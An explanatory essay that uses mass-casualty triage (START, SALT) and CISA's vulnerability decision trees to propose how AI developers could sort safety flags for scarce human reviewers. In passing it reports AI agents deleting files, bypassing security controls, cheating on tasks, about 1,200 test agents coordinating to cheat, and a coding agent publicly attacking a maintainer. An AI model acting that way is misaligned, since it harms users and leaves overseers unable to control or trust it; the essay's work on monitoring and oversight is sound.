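# Mass-casualty triage as a model for allocating human safety reviewers across deployed AI models

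## The shortage of human reviewers and the idea of triage

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when there are too few people to deal with all of them at once. Ambulance crews practise it after train crashes, earthquakes and bombings, when a handful of paramedics may face a hundred injured people. Companies that develop AI models have a similar shortage of safety reviewers. A large developer runs several models at once, some as chatbots and some as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Automated monitors check much of this activity for signs of danger, and they pick out more than the company's safety staff can read. A flag is any item that a monitor, an employee or an outsider sends to those staff for review.

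When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare kind of conversation produces a long queue for human reviewers. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). If one user in ten thousand set off one flag a week, there would be 90,000 flags a week. At ten minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours to read, which is a full working week for 375 people. This rate is hypothetical, and the true one may be far lower or higher.

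### What reviewers read and what they can do

The best-documented kind of safety review deals with people who talk to a chatbot about violence or suicide. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for violence. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag accounts and conversations. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect an alarming phrase but miss what the person meant. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, move it down the queue as low risk, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

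OpenAI escalates a limited number of cases to a slower investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, they notify the police. They do not require a named target, a weapon and a date, because a user planning violence may never type them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

Two conversations that suggest an equal risk of death can call for different actions, depending on whose life is at risk. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explained that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The chatbot offers crisis resources instead. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, the company has since added alerts, which it may send to the parent by email, text message or push notification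 when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

Some misuse needs specialists from the start. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes internal expert review of sexual material involving children, which happens only after a classifier has flagged potential abuse. The company bans the accounts and, where apparent abuse material is involved, reports them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Investigators handle propaganda and other organised misuse. OpenAI (2026) names one such team, Intelligence and Investigations, in the programme of a public talk. Their cases can grow well beyond the first evidence. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a fake think tank, a website of misattributed academic work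 and a cluster of accounts to ban.

With agents, the concern is the model's behavior rather than the user's. An agent may delete files without permission, bypass a security control or cheat on its task, and a monitor that reads its actions can send the session to an engineer or a security specialist. OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way. Unlike someone reviewing a finished conversation, a reviewer who catches an agent in the middle of a task can pause it before its next step.

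Models also misbehave during testing, and the developer's own researchers usually have to read the transcripts, sometimes with outside evaluators. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes a test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on a message board to cheat. The company missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May. People who read transcripts can escalate what they find, but they may not have the authority to stop a test. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard also carried, reports that two employees warned in emails that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, a problem that more reviewers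 would not have solved.

Finally, reports come from outside the company. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Users, victims, other companies and government bodies may each know part of what happened, so several flags can concern one incident. In a study Wei and Heim cite on collisions between wildlife and aircraft, air traffic staff had supplied 7% of the reports in the American regulator's database and had added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Safety reviewers waste time if they treat such duplicates as separate cases, but they may miss important details if they close them unread.

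Outside reports may also go to a regulator or a public database. Both can make information public, and a regulator may be able to order an audit, but neither can ban a user or pause an agent the same day, so the developer's own staff still have to handle urgent cases.

### What is known about staffing and backlog

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed users who were planning to harm others, but it did not say how many reviewers there were. Its longer account of April 2026 also omits the number of reviewers, along with the number of flags and the waiting times.

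Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. The article, which opens with a former reviewer, is the most direct public evidence of a backlog at an AI developer, and it fits with what OpenAI has written about the size of the team. We can't work out a ratio of flagged messages to reviewers from it, because "millions of messages" might mean millions that a monitor has already picked out, or a much larger body of chats in which a few hundred are dangerous. If a monitor has picked out millions, the company needs either many more people or a stricter monitor. If there are only a few hundred dangerous chats among all the others, a good way of sorting them could help a lot.

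In some cases help reportedly came late or not at all, though a shortage of staff is only one possible cause. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on OpenAI's parental alerts. An alert can fail because the software missed the distress, or because a reviewer got to it too late or judged it harmless. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that almost none of the group's reports of harmful content were answered. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes outsiders can catch what reviewers miss, but a company may read a report without replying, and the group has an interest in showing the company at its worst.

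The person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had entertained ideas of mass violence in conversations with ChatGPT for months, according to a *Mother Jones* investigation summarised in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026). That is a long time by the standards of emergency medicine, and it would have allowed a careful second reading if somebody had picked out the conversations and sent them on. OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may look harmless and that the danger may show only in the pattern across a long conversation or several of them. A reviewer who glances at one flagged message will not see that pattern.

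Some dangerous conversations are never flagged. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and missed the scale of the disturbing conversations that users were having with the chatbot. Triage helps only with cases that somebody has found, and ambulance crews have the same trouble with people trapped under rubble.

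Not everyone who reads chats is safety staff. Under what Cox calls Project Lily, OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations in order to improve the product. They rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and internal documents show them training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the text, though some gets through. These are sensible privacy protections, but they leave the contractors badly placed to ban anyone or warn a parent. Anthropic, another large developer, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. If a contractor reports a threat, the report joins other flags in the queue for the much smaller group who can act on it.

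### Sorting by urgency

The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice grew out of military surgery. It gives priority to the patients who will lose most by waiting, rather than those who arrived first. First come, first served is fair and simple, and it works well when everyone can safely wait. After a bombing, however, someone with a broken wrist may reach the ambulance first while someone further back bleeds to death within minutes.

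A hospital emergency department on a normal night sorts its patients but expects to treat them all. In a mass-casualty incident, the injured far outnumber the staff, so crews try to save as many people as they can with what they have. That can mean delaying care for the worst injured. Crews class casualties as "expectant" if they are unlikely to survive with the resources available, and treat them last.

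Mass-casualty triage has two stages. In the first-pass sort, or primary triage, a responder assigns each casualty a category from a few simple signs and moves on without attempting a diagnosis. The best-known American version is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a 1983 protocol from California that checks walking, breathing, circulation and response to commands. Later, in secondary re-triage, someone with more expertise and time reassesses the casualties and can raise or lower their categories.

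At an AI developer, a trained first-pass reviewer would handle the first stage, reading each flag briefly and assigning it a category. An expert reviewer, such as a specialist in security, alignment or mental health, would handle the second, investigating the flags passed on.

A hypothetical example shows how much such a sort could help. Suppose 600 flags are waiting, 12 of them are urgent, and a single reviewer needs ten minutes to read each one properly. Working in order of arrival, the reviewer can read 48 flags in an eight-hour shift, including, on average, about one urgent flag. If the reviewer first spends 20 seconds on each flag, the sort takes three hours and twenty minutes and leaves time for only 28 full readings. But if the 28 flags that looked worst include 9 of the 12 urgent ones, the reviewer reaches nine people in danger instead of about one.

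Two kinds of error remain. Overtriage is the share of cases labelled urgent that are not urgent, here 19 out of 28, or 68%. Undertriage is the share of urgent cases placed in a lower category, here 3 out of 12, or 25%. The gain depends entirely on how much the reviewer can learn in 20 seconds. If the quick signs were no better than chance, the 28 full readings would turn up an urgent flag only about half the time, and the reviewer would have done better to skip the sort and read the flags in the order they arrived.

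Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies START to a developer's safety review, so any translation of its medical steps into reviewing steps still needs testing. The closest existing practice is OpenAI's two-stage process, in which reviewers read flags in context and then investigate a few more deeply. The first stage is slower than a paramedic's initial assessment, and reviewers decide whether a user has broken the rules as well as whether anyone is in danger. OpenAI has not explained in what order reviewers take the flags or how soon they must reach each one, both of which a triage protocol would specify.

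The comparison between medical triage and human safety review looks weak in two places. First, a paramedic examines the injured body directly, while a reviewer examines a flagged piece of text or record of actions, and the person in danger may be the user, a stranger or nobody. The quick signs that work on a body may have no counterpart in a transcript. Second, START was made for a surge, a sudden and temporary load that exceeds normal capacity. Crews know that the number of injured is finite and that help is on the way. Flags arrive every day, with occasional bursts, and if they keep arriving faster than staff can read them, sorting changes which flags go unread but does not reduce the number unread.

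## How START sorts casualties, and how accurately

Staff at Hoag Hospital and the fire department in Newport Beach developed START for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. According to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, it is now the most widely used mass-casualty triage system in the United States.

### Four checks in a fixed order

A responder first calls out to everybody at the scene and asks those who can walk to go to a particular spot. Everyone who gets there receives a green tag, for minor injuries. The responder then goes to each person left behind and makes up to four checks, always in the same order:

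1. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the responder repositions the head to open the airway. Someone who still does not breathe gets a black tag (deceased). Someone who starts breathing gets a red tag (immediate).
2. Is the casualty taking more than 30 breaths a minute? If so, the tag is red.
3. Is there a pulse at the wrist? If not, the tag is red. Some responders press on a fingertip instead, and use a red tag if the colour takes more than two seconds to return, a test known as capillary refill.
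4. Can the casualty follow a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand"? If not, the tag is red.

Anyone who passes all four checks gets a yellow tag (delayed), which means the injuries may be serious but treatment can wait. Responders remember the cut-offs as "30-2-can do".

These checks are quick substitutes for slower measurements. Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Mass Casualty Triage*, explain that people who walk when asked have shown that enough blood is reaching the brain and that they can follow an instruction. They probably also have a pulse at the wrist. The pulse check stands in for blood pressure, which takes too long to measure in a crowd. Capillary refill is a weaker substitute, because responders can't see it in the dark and cold skin distorts it.

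Suppose a bus overturns and injures three people. A man with a bleeding arm walks to the meeting point, so the responder gives him a green tag without checking his breathing. A woman is lying in the aisle with a broken thigh. She is taking 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand when asked, so she gets a yellow tag. Another man is lying near her with no visible wound, but he is taking 36 breaths a minute, so the responder gives him a red tag without checking his pulse. He will go to hospital before the woman, even though her injury looks worse.

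START is fast because the checks come in a fixed order and a single failed check settles the category. Responders don't diagnose, so a casualty who is breathing too quickly gets a red tag whether the cause is a punctured lung, blood loss or panic. The only treatment is to open the airway and control bleeding, which goes against paramedics' habit of treating each patient they reach. In a simulation that Lerner and colleagues describe, each assessment took about 30 seconds.

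START also takes little time to learn. For *A two-hour intervention using START improves prehospital triage*, Risavi and colleagues gave 109 responders a written test before and after a two-hour lesson. Lerner and colleagues report that the average score rose from 55% to 75%. But a written test may not predict how well someone sorts real casualties. The skill can fade. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a German guideline by Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025), cites a study by Dittmar and colleagues of ambulance crews trained in a different algorithm. The crews' accuracy was 84% at first and 77% at least a year later, although only 22 of the original 76 people took the second test.

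START's simplicity limits its usefulness, because responders apply the same cut-offs whether they have four ambulances or sixteen, and they have no rule for choosing between two people with red tags.

### What SALT adds

In 2008 a committee of American emergency physicians, surgeons and paramedics, including Lerner, reviewed nine triage systems and found the evidence for each too weak to make it a national standard. It combined parts of them into a new system, SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, treatment and/or transport).

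Under SALT, the responder asks people to walk and then asks those who remain to wave. The responder then assesses people individually, starting with anyone who lies still or has an obvious threat to life such as heavy bleeding, followed by those who waved and then those who walked. While assessing each person, the responder can stop severe bleeding, open the airway, release trapped air from the chest or inject an antidote. The committee allowed these treatments only where they are quick, the supplies are at hand and the responder knows how to give them.

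The responder then checks whether the casualty obeys commands, has a pulse, is breathing without distress and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. A casualty who passes every check gets a green tag if the injuries are only minor, or a yellow tag if they are more serious. A casualty who fails any check gets a red tag if the responder judges that they are likely to survive with the resources available, or a grey tag, for "expectant", if not.

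START's four checks don't weigh a casualty's chance of survival against the resources available, so a dying person who is still breathing will usually get a red tag and may take up an ambulance that could have saved someone else. With SALT, the same injury might get a grey tag when there are four ambulances and a red one when there are sixteen. Lerner and colleagues wanted responders to reassess grey casualties often as help arrives. They also allowed inexperienced responders to tag these casualties red until someone more qualified could assess them.

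SALT therefore requires more judgment from the responder, who has to decide which injuries are minor and who is likely to live. The committee stated that it works only when all the casualties are at one scene at one time. It would not work in a large biological incident, where patients, like safety flags, turn up at different times and in many places.

### Badly injured people who can walk

Suppose the man with the bleeding arm also has a small, deep wound in his chest. He can still walk, so under START he gets a green tag and waits with the people who have bruises. START's checks detect only the effects an injury has already had on breathing, circulation or consciousness, so they cannot detect a wound that will have those effects in twenty minutes.

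In theory, START would tag someone who has lost an arm as green if they could walk across a parking lot. Michael Juntunen, a paramedic who manages ambulance operations at Mayo Clinic, calls this "a big miss of START" in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021). The US health department's white paper *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage* (2019) similarly criticizes the criteria that ambulance crews commonly use for omitting a quick look for penetrating wounds to the trunk. The department's experts recommend looking for these wounds early, because they can kill someone who seems to be in good condition.

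SALT reduces the problem because people who can walk are still assessed individually, though last. The man with the chest wound still has to wait, perhaps for a long time. Many walkers also make their own way to the nearest hospital and fill it before the worst injured arrive, which is one reason the SALT committee wanted responders to give them clear directions.

Another weakness of the walking test is that it doesn't account for age. In a study included by Suda and colleagues, Cross and colleagues moved everyone over 60 from green to yellow, which only slightly improved START's predictions of death.

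### How often START gets it right

To measure accuracy, researchers must decide which category each casualty should have received. Lerner and colleagues noted that medicine had no agreed standard for this, and the choice of standard greatly affects the results.

Garner, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Comparative analysis of multiple-casualty incident triage algorithms*, applied several triage systems to the records of 1,144 adults whom ambulances had taken to two trauma centres. START picked out 85% of the severely injured patients (its sensitivity) and correctly left out 86% of the others (its specificity). A version of START that checks the wrist pulse instead of capillary refill had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 91%. CareFlight, an Australian system that also leaves out the breathing rate, scored 82% and 96%. START's extra checks therefore caught few additional patients and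 raised many false alarms. Three of the researchers worked for the Australian medical service that shares CareFlight's name, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison.

Most of these patients had been injured alone or in small groups, and the researchers sorted them afterwards from written records. Garner and colleagues warned that the best system in their study might not be the best in a real disaster.

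In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) examined the use of START in a real disaster. On 23 April 2002, a commuter train carrying 262 people collided head-on with a freight train in Orange County, California, and paramedics sorted the casualties with START. The researchers later read the hospital records of 148 of them. They counted patients as truly immediate if they had needed urgent care within six hours, such as a blood transfusion, help with breathing or surgery for something other than a broken bone. Patients who stayed in hospital for at least a day without such care counted as delayed, and the rest as minor.

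The paramedics chose the right category for 66 patients, too high a category for 79 and too low a category for 3. Only 2 of the 22 people with red tags needed immediate care, so the other 20 (91%) were overtriaged. But both people who needed immediate care received red tags, and none of the 3 who were sorted too low needed any demanding treatment.

START's rules don't explain all of these errors. Seven people with yellow or red tags were walking at the scene, according to records, and all seven turned out to have minor injuries. Paramedics also seem to have treated anyone strapped to a backboard as unable to walk, and to have given red tags to conscious people who couldn't remember the crash. Kahn and colleagues could not separate the algorithm's faults from those of its users. Conditions were unusually good because many of the responders were already less than two miles away, at the site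 of a mass-casualty drill the county had planned for about an hour later.

In another study, most of the errors went the other way. Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, applied START and SALT to 100 charts from a trauma centre in Ohio. START gave the right category to 55 patients, too low a category to 33 and too high a category to 12. SALT did somewhat better, with 65 right, 30 too low and 5 too high. Of the 29 patients who counted as immediate, START put only 4 in the red category.

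Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Simple triage and rapid treatment protocol for emergency department mass casualty incident*, studied 47 people whom nurses had sorted with START as they arrived at a hospital after a train crash. Compared with a panel's agreed standard, the nurses sorted 29 patients correctly, 16 too low and 2 too high. They did not miss anyone in the immediate or deceased categories, so the 16 were probably people with moderate injuries who were given green tags.

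The percentages below are shares of all patients, which is how these studies count overtriage and undertriage.

| Study | Patients | Who sorted them | Correct | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 148, train crash | Paramedics at the scene | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 100, ordinary trauma | Researchers, from charts | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Lin and colleagues | 47, train crash | Hospital nurses | 62% | 4% | 34% |

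### Why the errors point in different directions

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of patients. A patient with minor injuries can be sorted correctly or too high, but never too low. In the train crash Kahn studied, 120 of the 148 patients had minor injuries, so the undertriage rate could not have exceeded 19%, even if paramedics had sorted every other patient too low. Bhalla and colleagues found a rate of 33% in a sample where 40 of the 100 patients had more than minor injuries. START sorted 33 of those 40 too low.

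The studies also define a correct triage category differently. Bhalla and colleagues counted patients as immediate (red) if they had surgery, a transfusion or certain other procedures within 12 hours. By that standard, a stable patient who has surgery on a broken leg after eight hours would be red. Under Kahn's criteria, which exclude most bone surgery, the same patient would be yellow. A yellow tag for the woman on the bus could therefore count as correct under Kahn's criteria and as undertriage under Bhalla's.

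Who does the sorting probably matters too. A paramedic with a frightened passenger on a backboard may choose a higher category to be safe. A researcher who reads the chart months later can apply the rules strictly, but has to rely on what somebody wrote down. The mix of patients and the standard are the best supported of these explanations, because their effect follows from the studies' own numbers and definitions.

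A developer testing a quick method for sorting safety flags would face the same difficulty. If nearly all the flags in its sample were harmless, undertriaged flags would be a small share of the total even if the method missed most of the dangerous ones.

### The average over many studies

*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of START and combined the results of those with enough data. On average, responders chose the right category for 73% of casualties, too high a category for 14% and too low for 10%. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27% to 99%. By category, accuracy was lowest for yellow, at 66%, and between 80% and 87% for the other colours.

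The 73% measures something different from the much poorer results from hospital records. Most of the studies used simulated casualties, such as actors in make-up or descriptions on paper. Researchers who stated their standard of correctness usually relied on expert opinion. A responder who scores well in such a study has applied START as the experts would, but START may still fail to identify the people who need treatment first. Franc and colleagues thought 73% was too low for a reliable tool and called for a better one. They found that rival systems were about as inconsistent, with recent results for SALT ranging from 52% to 79%.

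The evidence on whether START puts people in the right order is more encouraging. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Disaster Triage Methods in Pediatric, Adult, and Geriatric Patients* (Cross and Cicero, 2013) applied six methods to 530,695 records from an American trauma registry and checked them against deaths in hospital. Each method's score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random patient who died had a more urgent category than a random patient who survived, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. START scored 0.85, according to Suda and colleagues. The Sacco method, which calculates a numerical priority for each patient, did best at 0.883.

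Kahn and colleagues calculated a similar measure for the train crash. If two passengers' injuries turned out to differ in severity, there was an 81% chance that the more badly injured one had received the higher category. Passengers with red tags also reached hospital about 55 minutes before the others. There was no such difference between yellow and green, probably because almost all the green passengers travelled there in two large buses.

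START can put more than half the casualties in the wrong category and still get the most seriously injured to hospital first. That order matters most when ambulances are scarce, although putting too many people in the red category may still cause deaths by delaying those who can't wait. A mistaken black tag is more serious, because the person may receive no treatment at all. For most of the methods in Cross and Cicero's data, about 10% of the patients labelled dead survived, and for CareFlight 41% did. Even 10% is a serious error rate, although fewer would have survived in a disaster, because these were ordinary trauma patients with a hospital's full attention.

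Suda and colleagues concluded that no triage algorithm was better than the others in every respect, and recommended regular training in whichever one a hospital uses.

### What crews do in real disasters

Crews often abandon formal triage in real disasters. Among American ambulance staff who have experienced both drills and real incidents, about nine in ten report using triage tags in drills, but only about a third in real incidents. *Mass Casualty Trauma Triage*, a white paper that draws on interviews with people who responded to mass shootings and bombings, likewise found that crews often do not follow their own protocols. A scene may be too large or dangerous for crews to sort patients in an orderly way. The paper generally favours getting patients to hospital quickly over sorting them formally at the scene.

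Crews can set priorities without an algorithm. After a terrorist attack in Würzburg, Germany, rescuers used no triage algorithm, not even mSTART, the modified version of START that is standard in Bavaria. *Structured analysis, evaluation and report of the emergency response to a terrorist attack in Wuerzburg* found that they still treated casualties and chose hospitals according to urgency, and that they reported the results of their first sort eight minutes after arriving.

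The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 shows how a formal sort can break down. Two bombs exploded 13 seconds apart near the finish line, killing three people and injuring 264, according to the official *After Action Report for the Response to the 2013 Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014). EMS1's *5 triage lessons learned from the Boston Marathon Bombing* reports a conference account by physicians who were there. Most people with minor injuries had already fled, almost nobody fitted the yellow category, and nearly everyone left at the scene was red. The tags were hard to slide in and out of their plastic sleeves, and many ended up on the ground, away from their patients. Police also warned of another possible bomb, so people had to be moved urgently. Responders cleared nearly everyone from the site of the first explosion within 18 minutes.

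Everyone whom crews took from the scene to a hospital survived, but Boston had far more help at hand than most disaster scenes. The organisers had added medical staff and supplies after a very hot race the year before, and 68 ambulances were on their way to the staging area within 15 minutes. The survival rate therefore doesn't show that formal triage is unnecessary.

Staff in a medical tent near the finish line did most of the sorting. They examined the casualties more thoroughly and sent the most critical to hospital first. START would have helped little with that choice, because almost all of them would have had the same red tag.

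## A first-pass sort for AI safety flags

START relies on signs that a responder can check in seconds. A first-pass reviewer of AI safety flags likewise needs facts that take at most a minute or two to find and that help predict how soon harm could follow.

### What a reviewer can find out in a minute

Software can use a developer's existing logs to show whether a session is still running, which tools and systems an agent can use, and whether other sessions have raised similar flags in the past hour. A reviewer can skim the text to see whether a user has mentioned a weapon, a place or a time.

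A user's intentions take much longer to judge. Someone who describes killing a colleague may be writing a novel, venting anger or planning to do it, and an expert may need an hour with the whole conversation to tell which. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria and left out intent, partly because responders can rarely establish it during triage. The World Health Organization's rules on reporting outbreaks, which they used as a precedent, apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

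Severity is hard to rate even without a queue. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports of ten incidents and rated each one's severity in ten categories of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Researchers usually call that score "fair". If experts differ this much about events that are already over, a reviewer with one minute probably shouldn't have to rate a flag on a five-point scale. Yes-or-no questions about visible facts look safer, although people can disagree about those too.

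It is less clear which visible facts predict urgency. Researchers were able to check START's categories against deaths in more than half a million hospital records, but no AI developer seems to have published a similar set of flags with their outcomes. For now, the questions have to be chosen by reasoning.

Speed matters as much as it does at a crash site. In the earlier example, 600 flags were waiting and each took 20 seconds to sort. At 90 seconds each, the sort would take 15 hours, nearly two shifts, before anyone had read a flag properly. Software should therefore fill in as many of the answers as it can.

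### Four questions in a fixed order

The sort below is an untested illustration that uses START's colours. A red flag goes to an expert reviewer at once, and the first-pass reviewer pauses the agent if one is running. An expert reads a yellow flag within the day, and a green flag waits in the ordinary queue.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the activity already stopped? | Go to question 4 | Go to question 2 |
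| 2. Can it act on people or systems outside its own session? | Go to question 3 | Go to question 4 |
| 3. Is it spreading to other sessions or models? | Red | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Is serious harm to a person plausible within hours? | Red | Yellow if the activity is still running and can act outside its session, otherwise green |

The first three answers can come mostly from logs. The fourth comes last because someone has to read the text and make a judgment. A spreading problem gets a red tag immediately because every minute of delay adds more sessions to clean up.

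A finished conversation doesn't automatically get a green tag, since a user can close the chat and then hurt someone. An automatic green tag would repeat START's mistake of giving one to everyone who can walk. The second question is about the safety of people other than the user, and the fourth covers the user's own safety.

Here is how the sort would handle four invented flags:

- **A coding agent can't open a locked folder on the company's network and is trying one way in after another.** It is still running and can reach other systems, but it isn't spreading and nobody is in physical danger. The flag is yellow.
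- **During a test, an agent leaves instructions in a shared file, and two other agents begin to follow them.** The flag is red at the third question, and the reviewer doesn't need to consider the fourth.
- **A user wrote that they had a bottle of pills and would take them tonight, then ended the chat.** The activity has stopped, so the reviewer goes straight to the fourth question. The flag is red.
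- **A user asked what time a school opens its doors, then ended the chat.** Nothing in the message suggests harm within hours, so the flag is green, like a flag on a novelist's finished murder scene. But this user has spent three weeks asking the chatbot about guns.

The last user is like the man with the small, deep chest wound who, under START, waits with the people who have bruises. The reviewer has answered every question correctly but still sorted the flag too low, because one message doesn't show the dangerous pattern. Software could show how many earlier flags the account has, and a rule could raise any green flag to yellow when there are several. Experts would then have more yellow flags to read, many of them from novelists whose fiction is flagged repeatedly.

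The sort could also get a reviewer to the coding agent too late. The agent might delete years of company records in ten minutes, but if nobody is injured, its flag is yellow and can wait most of a day. A developer could expand the fourth question to include serious damage to computer systems, or pause every running agent as soon as a monitor flags it.

### A similar sort for software flaws

Computer security has a working system of this kind. Organisations learn of more flaws in their software than they can fix at once, and a flaw matters more if attackers can reach it. In 2019 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, created Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which ranks flaws using decision trees.

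CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own decision tree, which has four outcomes. "Track" means a flaw needs no action yet beyond routine updates, and "Track*" means staff should watch it more closely. "Attend" means supervisors get involved and staff should fix the flaw faster than usual. "Act" means the organisation's leaders get involved as well and staff should fix it as soon as possible. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* includes a design rule that every question and outcome must be explainable to a non-expert.

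In June 2026 CISA made a simpler tree compulsory for most civilian federal agencies. The tree in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has four questions. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have exploited? Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network? Can attackers automate the whole attack? Would a successful attack give them partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out a deadline for each of the sixteen combinations of answers, including these six:

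| Known to be exploited | Publicly exposed | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Total | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Severity alone does not make a flaw urgent. A flaw that would give an attacker total control can wait for the next major upgrade if nobody is known to have exploited it, outsiders can't reach the machine and the attack is hard to automate. Triage similarly ranks the woman with the broken thigh behind the man who is breathing too fast.

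In START, one bad answer can put a case in the most urgent group, whereas the tree puts a flaw in that group, with a three-day deadline, only if at least three of the four answers are bad. A developer could treat flags the same way and give a red tag only to certain combinations of answers. Two test agents that copy a harmless joke from each other would then no longer count as an emergency. But the reviewer would have to answer all four questions every time, which is slower than START.

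The division of labour may be the most useful feature for a developer to copy. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every catalogued flaw, and each agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. Similarly, a developer's security team could study a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) once, and software could attach the team's findings to every new flag in which that prompt appears. This would not work for conversations about suicide, because the details differ each time.

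A developer would also have to rewrite the question about harm. In CISA's *SSVC Calculator*, the highest level of physical harm means that several deaths are likely. The user with the pills would fall below that level, even though a reviewer may have only an hour or two to help.

The tree's use shows that large organisations are willing to make decisions with four questions and a table. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, has set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for adopting rules that match the directive. There is less evidence that the tree puts flaws in the right order. CISA reports that SSVC has helped it set priorities but gives no figures. Software flaws also leave more time for a decision, because the shortest deadline is three days.

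### Escalation criteria tried on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria in a way that a developer could repeat with its own. They arranged eight criteria in a flowchart and applied it to ten incidents. An incident could end as "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (other countries should know about it) or "discard". For each incident, they worked out whether the flowchart would have raised the alarm, at which step and on what evidence, and then changed some details to see when the outcome would change.

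The flowchart escalated five incidents, including a spying campaign in which state-linked hackers used Anthropic's coding agent. It issued an alert for two, including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It discarded three: an alleged poison plot with no confirmed AI involvement, the military use of AI to choose targets, and a failure to pass on a warning.

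The failed warning is the most instructive case for safety reviewers. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The flowchart's first criterion is whether AI was a cause of the incident, and it excluded this case because AI was only a channel through which someone might have spotted the danger. That criterion is reasonable in a system for incidents that AI causes, but a developer that began its own sort by asking whether its model was to blame would set aside some of its most urgent flags.

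Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four faults in existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. One fault is that many rules apply only after somebody has confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer may see the theft but never learn what the thieves did next. The fourth question in the illustrative sort avoids this problem because it requires only that harm be plausible, but it would still miss the theft if the danger to people were weeks away. The flowchart has a separate step for such cases, which calls for immediate escalation if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if its weights have leaked or if the developer has lost control of it. A developer could put a short list like this ahead of the four questions.

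Some thresholds are also hard to apply. One SB 53 threshold, death or serious injury to more than 50 people, is clear but leaves out a great deal of harm. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", which developers have no agreed way to measure. "Serious harm" in the illustrative sort has the same weakness, so reviewers would need a page of worked examples to apply it consistently.

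Other harms are visible only in the aggregate. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A reviewer might rate each image as moderately harmful, although the combined harm was severe. The flowchart accounted for this by grouping incidents with a common cause before rating them. Even then, neither the images nor a second case, psychological harm to chatbot users, reached "severe" in any single category of harm, so it is unclear how the written rules alone would have escalated them.

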